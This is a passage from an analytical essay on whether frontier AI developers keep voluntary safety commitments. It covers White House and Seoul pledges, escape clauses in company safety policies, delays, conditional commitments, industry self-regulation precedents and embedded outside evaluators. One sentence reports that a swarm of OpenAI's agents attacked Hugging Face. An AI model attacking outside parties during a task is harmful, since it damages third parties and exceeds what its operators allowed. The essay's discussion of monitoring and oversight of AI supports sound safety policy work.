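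The Accord had no timetable either until December 3, when officials met representatives of all six companies. The White House then announced several dates, in wording that was firmer for some steps than for others (quoted in CNA, 2026).

| Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Agreed |
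| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | December 31, 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | January 31, 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | "Will aim to" |

All of these were plans, and the White House did not report that any company had completed one. The dates make it easier to check compliance with the Accord, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. But hiring an auditor or announcing a process is only preparation for the audit or the controls themselves, so a company could meet every date in the table before any outsider had examined one of its models.

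The board committee meetings are the weakest part of the timetable, because the companies only said they would aim to hold them. They are also the only step in the table that includes a review of a company's compliance with the Accord as a whole.

### Did signing change what companies did?

Even perfect compliance would not prove that a commitment made companies safer, because the most careful companies may be the most willing to sign (a selection problem).

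The White House scores cannot solve this problem, because all 16 companies had signed, leaving no outside group to compare them with, and there are no scores from before July 2023. A company that already satisfied 24 of the 30 indicators and changed nothing would score 80%, while one that went from three indicators to 15 would score only 50%, despite changing far more. The automated part of the search also included company actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed.

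Companies can also write commitments to fit what they already do, and it is reasonable to suspect this of the Accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed it and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support, according to reports that Stan summarises. Both companies then signed it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had previously promised to.

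Writing down existing practice can still be useful. It may stop a company from quietly dropping a safeguard when competition increases, and it gives slower companies a standard to copy. Zuckerberg defended the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree to. But a score taken on a single date cannot show whether the commitments later kept companies from dropping safeguards.

The best evidence that a joint commitment changed behaviour comes from the Seoul policies. METR's first report on such policies, in August 2024, covered three. In March 2025, just after the deadline at the Paris summit, METR counted twelve, and the number stayed the same until at least December 2025. One would expect this pattern if the commitment had prompted companies to publish. Some might have done so anyway as their models improved, and the first report may have missed a policy or two. But if better models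 had been the main cause, the number would probably have kept rising after March.

All twelve companies in METR's count had signed the Seoul commitments or joined them later. This fits the idea that the commitments had an effect, but a company that already planned to publish a policy would have had little reason not to join. The evidence shows that companies published policies, but not that they tested their models more thoroughly or delayed a release because of the commitments.

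There are weaker signs that the White House commitments had an effect. FedScoop reports that Google and Salesforce published progress updates, and that there is some evidence the commitments pushed companies to be more open. It also says it isn't clear that companies took these steps only because of the pledge.

In a better test, each company would publish a short account of its current practices before signing, then report six months later on what it had changed. Wang and colleagues recommend a report of this kind, partly to show what companies did that they would not have done without the commitments. The Accord's signatories could still publish a baseline, since their deadlines for the new controls fall at the end of December and January.

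### From promises to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that a promise may matter most as a draft for later rules, so compliance is the wrong measure. The safety policies are a documented example. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Sixteen companies then promised at Seoul to publish their own. In 2025, California and the European Union made such policies part of their rules for developers of advanced AI.

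California's law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, much as most voluntary policies already did. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code of practice also requires a framework, and it requires companies to define their risk levels in measurable terms, which many voluntary policies do not.

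These rules might have appeared without the Seoul commitments, since governments were already worried about advanced AI. But legislators could point to policies that leading companies had written themselves, which made it harder for those companies to call the requirement unworkable. The Accord allows for the same development, suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

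This defence supports voluntary commitments as a step towards enforcement more than as a replacement for it. It also depends on companies continuing to write ambitious policies once the law applies to them. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less and use vaguer words. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation under California's law, and the vague language they found in existing policies would make a violation harder to prove.

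## Will a developer bind itself when its rivals may not?

Without an agreement, a developer can still choose to test its models more thoroughly, admit outside evaluators or delay its next model. But it may fall behind if its rivals don't do the same. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore written clauses into their safety policies that let them take fewer precautions if their rivals are too close to them in capability or too careless about safety.

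### Escape clauses

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but kept the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar promises. Anthropic dropped the pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and its first section makes recommendations for the whole industry.

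*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, gives two of Anthropic's reasons for the change. If Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

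If every developer adopted a condition like Anthropic's, it would restrain at most one of them at a time, because only one can be ahead of all the others. The condition makes sense for each company separately, but in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest, it would restrain nobody and so could not slow the industry.

OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, states that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

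Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the updated framework singled out this clause. The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but the rival's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. A release is public, though, so outsiders can at least tell whether OpenAI had grounds to invoke the clause. They would find it harder to judge whether Anthropic's lead was significant.

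### A pledge that a rival matched

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to its work, whatever its rivals did. But he said limits on the pace of progress would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators.

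In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a theory of why rivals might copy a promise like this, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a developer that binds itself gains something in return, and so do the rivals that follow it.

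The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, although OpenAI's quick agreement fits it. The reward also has to outweigh what the developer gives up. Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and staff time, and a better reputation among recruits might well make up for that. The reputation would have to be worth far more to make up for a delay of several months. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety.

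By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither gives them an employee's full access, because both have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI's pledge shows that a rival can match a promise within days, but if Mowshowitz is right, both companies can then deliver less than their promises suggested.

### The six-week delay

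On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The delay would last at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values.

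Anthropic made other sacrifices too. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones.

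None of this depended on rivals doing the same, unlike Anthropic's earlier position on a pause. In June, the company had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

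Anthropic offered no such proof of its own delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

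There is one reason to believe a delay took place. Anthropic had told investors in October, in the document it filed before selling shares, that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month. A false statement in such a document can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. But those penalties are for misleading investors, so Anthropic would face none for ending the delay early.

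The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. The company released new models on November 9, before Amodei announced the delay, and its shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement. That rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because a major share index was adding Anthropic the same day, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

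On November 30, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they built anything more powerful, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

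The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. The proposal builds on a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

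Such a limit would be easy to check only if all developers measured perplexity on the same text and kept that text out of their training data, because a model can memorise what it has seen. Two models that predict text equally well can also differ greatly in how safely they behave, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity.

A shared limit would restrain the leader first. If the leader reaches the limit two months before its nearest rival and spends three months improving its monitoring, the rival catches up. A developer that is behind may sign readily because it gives up nothing by agreeing to a limit it has not reached. The leader has more to lose, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said the pause had set it back against its competitors.

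Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar argument about an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not decisions each company makes as it goes along.

### How long can one developer wait?

A developer that delays for less time than its lead will still finish first. If it delays for longer, a rival overtakes it and reaches the dangerous capability first. If that rival takes less care, the extra delay doesn't make the world safer.

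Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese gap averages seven months and that open-weight models are four months behind closed ones. Six weeks is about a fifth of that Chinese gap and a third of the open-weight gap. If Anthropic's nearest American rival is two or three months behind, six weeks would use up about half of its lead or more.

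Suppose that, without any delay, developer A would have a dangerous capability now, B in two months, and C, a Chinese developer, in seven months. The table shows when the first of them would have it if some delayed.

| Who delays | Six-week delay | Six-month delay | Twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Now | Now | Now |
| A | 6 weeks | 2 months | 2 months |
| A and B | 6 weeks | 6 months | 7 months |
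| A, B and C | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |

A can gain the full six weeks alone, but it can't gain more than two months that way, and a six-month delay would leave it four months behind B. If B joins, the two American companies can gain up to seven months. They need C only for a longer delay. If B delayed without A, it would gain no time, so under the theory, a developer in second place has little reason to act first.

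These figures assume that other developers keep the same pace. A follower might speed up if it saw a chance to take the lead. It might also slow down, because some developers learn from a rival's released models and would have less to copy if the leader stopped releasing them. A developer also doesn't know its lead precisely. Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese gap range from four to fourteen months, so a company that counts on a seven-month lead could find that it has only four.

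Each company may also think itself the safest. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it leads and 60% if another developer does. By its own estimate, stopping alone and letting a rival pass would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. If its rival believes the same about itself, neither will fall behind voluntarily. But if both also think a joint delay would raise the chance to 90%, they would both prefer that to racing, even though they disagree about who should win.

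### Can a coalition manage without everyone?

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that the leading country could probably not make the world safe by stopping alone, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. But the team argues that an agreement to stop developing superintelligence could work without every country, though it would have to include the United States, China and the few other places that control the supply of advanced chips.

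That supply chain depends on a few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. Members of the coalition would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. They would also gather their own chips in monitored centres, partly so that outsiders could not rent them for forbidden training. An outsider would have trouble replacing its existing chips as they wore out.

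The proposal also gives outsiders reasons to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computing centres for beneficial uses, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring with poorer ones. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. The coalition could even use cyberattacks or seize hardware if a country seemed close to superintelligence. A member that wanted to leave would first spend twelve months helping to disable its own chip centres.

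MIRI admits that partial membership has dangers. Careful countries slow down while reckless ones continue, researchers may move abroad, and better algorithms could eventually reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. MIRI thinks this last process would take many years for a country with few chips.

The argument depends throughout on enforcement by governments, which can ban exports and seize hardware. AI developers have no such powers. A coalition of developers could use only the first part of the argument, that a group does not need everyone to join if the outsiders are far enough behind. For American companies, that would allow a joint delay of perhaps several months, but MIRI wants a halt until superintelligence is safe, which it says may take years.

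### "I will if you will"

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if and only if specified others do too. It suits a developer that would accept a delay but fears being the only one to delay. Suppose each of three developers is considering a delay that would set it back by 2 units and benefit each of the three, itself included, by 1.5 units.

| Others who delay | Payoff from delaying | Payoff from not delaying |
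|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

A developer that delays alone loses 0.5, while three that delay together gain 2.5 each. If each promises to delay only when both of the others do, none can end up delaying alone. Each also knows it will get nothing if it refuses, so promising is better than staying out. This works like a rule that an agreement takes effect only when everyone has joined, except that each developer sets its own condition.

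Developers that set their own conditions may choose ones that don't fit together. The table gives two sets of promises.

| | Promises that fit | Promises that deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| A delays if | B or C does | C does |
| B delays if | A does | A does |
| C delays if | A and B both do | A, B and a leading Chinese company all do |

We can work out what a set of promises will produce by assuming that everybody delays, removing anyone whose condition isn't met, and repeating until nothing changes. In the set where the promises fit, nobody is removed, so all three delay. In the other set, C drops out because the Chinese company has promised nothing, A drops out because C has, and B drops out because A has. So nobody delays, although all three were willing to and A and B hadn't asked for a Chinese company to take part.

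Even with the promises that fit, C can do better by withdrawing its own. A and B will delay whatever C does, so C would get 3 instead of 2.5. B could prevent this by insisting that both A and C delay. If C then withdrew, B would drop out, then A would too, and C would get nothing. Strict conditions discourage free-riding but make a deadlock more likely. C might also doubt that B would carry out its threat, since A and B would still gain 1 each by going ahead without C.

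Timing can cause a deadlock even when the developers' conditions are compatible. If each developer waits for another to start, nobody starts, and nobody has broken a promise. The developers need a common date, or a neutral party that collects the promises and announces when the conditions are met. Tech Trenches described Anthropic's position in June as a pledge it would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair if a developer chooses a condition that it expects to fail. A condition that named two or three rivals and a length of time would be a more serious offer, because those rivals could accept it.

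A conditional promise also doesn't address what happens after the delay has begun, when each of the three developers could gain 0.5 by secretly resuming work. If the others found out, their conditions would no longer be met and they could punish the first developer by resuming too. But that depends on their finding out, and nobody outside Anthropic could see when it stopped or restarted pretraining.

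### One commitment or several?

*Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) argues that climate negotiators should stop collecting separate national pledges and seek one common commitment, a price on carbon emissions that every country would accept if the others did. Separate pledges are hard to compare, and a country that raises its own has no assurance that others will follow. Under a common commitment, a country that agrees to a higher price gets a higher price from every other country too.

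In the earlier example of ten developers, a developer loses 2.5 if it adds the safeguard to its own pledge, but gains 6.5 if all ten adopt the safeguard in a common commitment.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested the idea with players whose costs and benefits differed. Groups that negotiated one uniform commitment cooperated more than either groups that negotiated individual commitments or groups that tried to tailor a common commitment to each player's situation. This held both when the experimenters enforced the agreements and when the agreements had to be self-enforcing, but enforcement helped the uniform commitment most.

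Two experiments described earlier also suggest that conditions help people reach an agreement. Contributions rose when Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm applied the lowest offer to everyone, and in Gerber and colleagues' experiment they were higher when an agreement needed all four players instead of three.

The result for uniform commitments seems to conflict with Kube and colleagues' finding that people often reject agreements that ignore their differences. A uniform commitment is simple to negotiate and easy to compare, but it can burden some parties much more than others. AI developers might reduce this problem by choosing a commitment that affects them more equally. For example, a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one would probably burden them more equally than a ban on publishing weights.

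Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next, while Anthropic's own trial of such a wait lasts 14 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much longer Anthropic is prepared to wait if its rivals must wait too. Anthropic could also make a conditional offer, such as promising to wait 60 days if OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI did. Companies might need legal advice before making such an offer, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

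### What would make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five factors that make a developer more likely to cooperate, and OpenAI summarised them in 2019. They are high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Each corresponds to a term in the earlier condition for when cooperation is rational. Trust is the probability that the others will cooperate, and the remaining four determine how high it has to be.

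In the earlier assurance game, a developer would adopt the safeguard only if it saw at least a 35% chance that the others would too. Changing a single payoff changes that threshold.

| Factor | Change to the example | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint adoption is worth 10 instead of 6.5 | 26% |
| Low exposure | Adopting without the others costs 1 instead of 3.5 | 13% |
| High advantage | Holding out while the others adopt earns 3 instead of 0 | 50% |
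| Shared downside | Holding out when the others do too costs 2 instead of 0 | 19% |

Exposure is the harm that a developer suffers when it cooperates and others don't. It explains why Anthropic could accept a six-week delay alone but set a condition about its lead for a pause of unknown length. Under Amodei's September plan, the United States would keep limiting chip exports to China while the companies slowed down. This would lower the companies' exposure to Chinese rivals but not to one another.

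A developer's advantage is what it can gain by holding out while the others cooperate. Manufacturers of USB connectors gain little by ignoring the common standard, because their products would then fit few devices. AI developers face no such penalty, since a model trained without a waiting period works just as well for customers. Unless buyers start to demand evidence of safety, a developer that skips the wait will keep whatever time it saves.

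To build trust, OpenAI recommended in 2019 that companies be open about what they spend on safety and work together on benchmarks. The embedded evaluators and Pachocki's shared measures of progress are both such steps. Yet trust is still low enough that people who follow the industry closely can doubt whether Anthropic's delay was real.

The companies would all benefit from the time a joint slowdown would give them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If he is right, a joint delay is more useful now than it was then.

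In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made the shared downside clearer. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But shared harm alone does not give a company a reason to take more care, as the example of ten developers showed. The incident hurt OpenAI more than its rivals because OpenAI then paused its own training, which gives the next company a more direct reason to be careful.

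## What can take the place of an enforcer?

An enforcer finds out whether a developer has broken its promise and imposes a penalty larger than what the developer saved by breaking it. In the example of ten developers, skipping the safeguard saves a developer 2.5, so a penalty slightly above 2.5 would deter it if detection were certain. If the others had only an even chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed 5, and with a one in ten chance it would have to exceed 25. A reward for keeping the promise could work instead, but somebody would still have to know which developers had kept it.

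Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and molecular biologists tried to regulate their own dangerous work long before AI companies did. Each group used a different mix of substitutes for an enforcer, with different results.

### A chemical industry code without sanctions

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct on safety and pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that every member had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. Members graded their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code,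 but it had never done so.

King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then scored each company by comparing its plants' emissions with those expected from plants of the same size in the same line of business.

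Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and their scores improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the code did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began to improve faster after 1990. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the code look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

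They blame opportunism for the result. A careless company that adopts a code looks the same as a careful one, and it can point to its membership if something goes wrong. Moreover, the members wanted to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve through publicity alone. AI developers have the same temptation, since a well-publicised accord could reduce public distrust without making any model safer.

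### What outside certification added

Two later studies accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined emissions, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents.

From 2005, the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) measured the effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) measured the effect on accidents.

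| Study | Plants and period | Effect on members' plants |
|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Joining raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Joining prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no discernible average effect on emissions |
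| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no significant effect on accidents |

The code seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members therefore had a self-interested reason to use what they learned from one another about preventing explosions. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary code will do more to stop a model from damaging its developer's own systems than to stop it from helping someone make a weapon.

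The results for certification are more discouraging because most critics of voluntary codes ask for outside audits. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the industry responded to his research by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that the changes seemed to be helping. The later studies, with data up to 2010, did not find the improvement he expected.

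One explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, which meant checking whether a company had procedures for setting goals and reviewing its progress. A company could have good procedures and still have high emissions. The external auditors that the White House Accord requires could make the same mistake if they only confirm that a developer has a process for assessing risk. To avoid this, they would have to test the models and examine decisions about releasing them.

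### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, has a much better reputation. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) called its success in regulating the industry from within surprising. INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect every US plant, gives each plant a score, and keeps the results private. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, so the head of a badly run company hears its evaluation in front of other executives.

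In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Its board consists entirely of nuclear executives, so this pressure came from the industry itself.

US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Utility officials give INPO part of the credit. A reactor that seldom breaks down is probably better run, but running time is not a direct measure of safety. Researchers also can't compare INPO members with non-members, the way King and Lenox did for the chemical industry, because every US operator took part.

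David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and industry critic, argued that INPO often failed. INPO's standards are stricter than the government's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum has already fallen below INPO's. Lochbaum (2008) pointed to Davis-Besse in Ohio, where INPO and the government both missed a serious decline, and to other plants that took a long time to recover. If peer pressure had worked at these plants, the owners would have corrected the problems before the regulator had to act. His cases show that INPO was unreliable, but not how many declines it stopped early, because the plants where it succeeded never made the news.

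People also disagree about why INPO works when it does. Claims Journal attributes its influence to the chief executives and the frank, private reviews rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. King and Lenox report that Rees gave more weight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. An executive who knows this has a reason to listen to INPO even if it never mentions the regulator.

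King and Lenox add that there were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and that government regulation limited competition between the operators. A utility could therefore help another run its reactor better without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers and recruit from the same small pool of researchers, so each has more to lose by helping the other.

### The biologists' pause

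Molecular biologists once stopped some dangerous work without inspectors or penalties, though only for a few months. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins, and the other would insert DNA from viruses that cause cancer. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and were giving up experiments of their own.

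Researchers appear to have generally observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace it with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, while still ruling out the most hazardous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

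Laboratories that depended on NIH grants had to follow those guidelines or risk losing the money. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the approval he needed, and NIH later cut some of his funding. Most of the laboratories that could do the work relied on a few public funders, so a single change to grant conditions reached nearly all of them.

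The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. Boyer co-founded one, Genentech, in 1976, and biotechnology companies soon followed the rules only voluntarily. Frontier AI developers are mostly in that position, since they raise money from investors and customers who compete to fund them. The biologists also had little revenue at stake in 1974, and mainly gave up scientific priority by pausing for seven months.

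Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a small group of experts can reach an agreement and keep it briefly, but weaker evidence that they could have kept it for years, because a funder with power over them soon took over.

### Evaluators inside the company

AI developers have begun to allow similar inspections. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used to work on much weaker terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit and took place under non-disclosure agreements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. For that review, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, though METR still saw mainly what Anthropic had written about itself.

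That changed in October 2026, when six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company computers and can use internal systems to roughly the same extent as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic restricts access to the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

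Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the information. Other evaluators have fewer rights.

| Level of access | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
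|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More internal information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes, so a favourable review from SecureBio should count for less than one from METR.

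The right to publish was hard to win. Before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access. Disputes over redactions will probably continue, because the same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

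Embedded evaluators can detect breaches but cannot punish them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change course, while METR can only publish and has access because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it, which removes one reason to be lenient, but the wish to keep their access could still make them lenient.

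The small number of reviewers is a further problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people could still check a few specific promises, such as whether the company had really postponed a training run.

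Better detection also makes every other substitute more useful. In the example of ten developers, if evaluators raised the chance of discovering a breach from one in ten to one in two, the loss of reputation or business needed to deter it would fall from 25 to 5.

### Comparing companies in front of their peers

Ranking makes poor performers visible to people whose opinions their leaders care about. INPO based its scores on inspections by experienced operators. Responsible Care also held meetings where companies could discuss one another's problems, but for many years members' only grades were the ones they gave themselves.

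The closest equivalents in AI are scores published by outside researchers, such as Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments and Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety policies. These scores are public, so customers and journalists can use them, but they depend on what companies choose to disclose. A ranking based on embedded evaluators' findings would be harder to manipulate. But developers might refuse to take part unless the ranking stayed private, as INPO's does, and a private ranking could influence only the executives who saw it.

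Ranking companies can punish a poor performer through embarrassment, which matters most when its peers expect to suffer from its mistakes. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 spill, wanted the oil industry to reform itself as the nuclear industry had. But it did not expect executives to discipline one another without help, and in *Safety is not proprietary* it also insisted on more effective government oversight.

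A ranking could also be useful without shaming anybody. If it showed that one developer had found a cheap way to secure its model weights, the others would have a practical reason to copy the method, though they would have no such reason to copy an expensive practice that mainly protected the public.

### Benefits for members only

A club can reward members with something that outsiders cannot get. In the example of ten developers, suppose membership brings a private benefit worth 3 and is open only to developers that adopt the safeguard. A developer is then 0.5 better off joining than staying out, however many others join. This solves the problem without any penalty, provided the club can exclude developers that do not comply.

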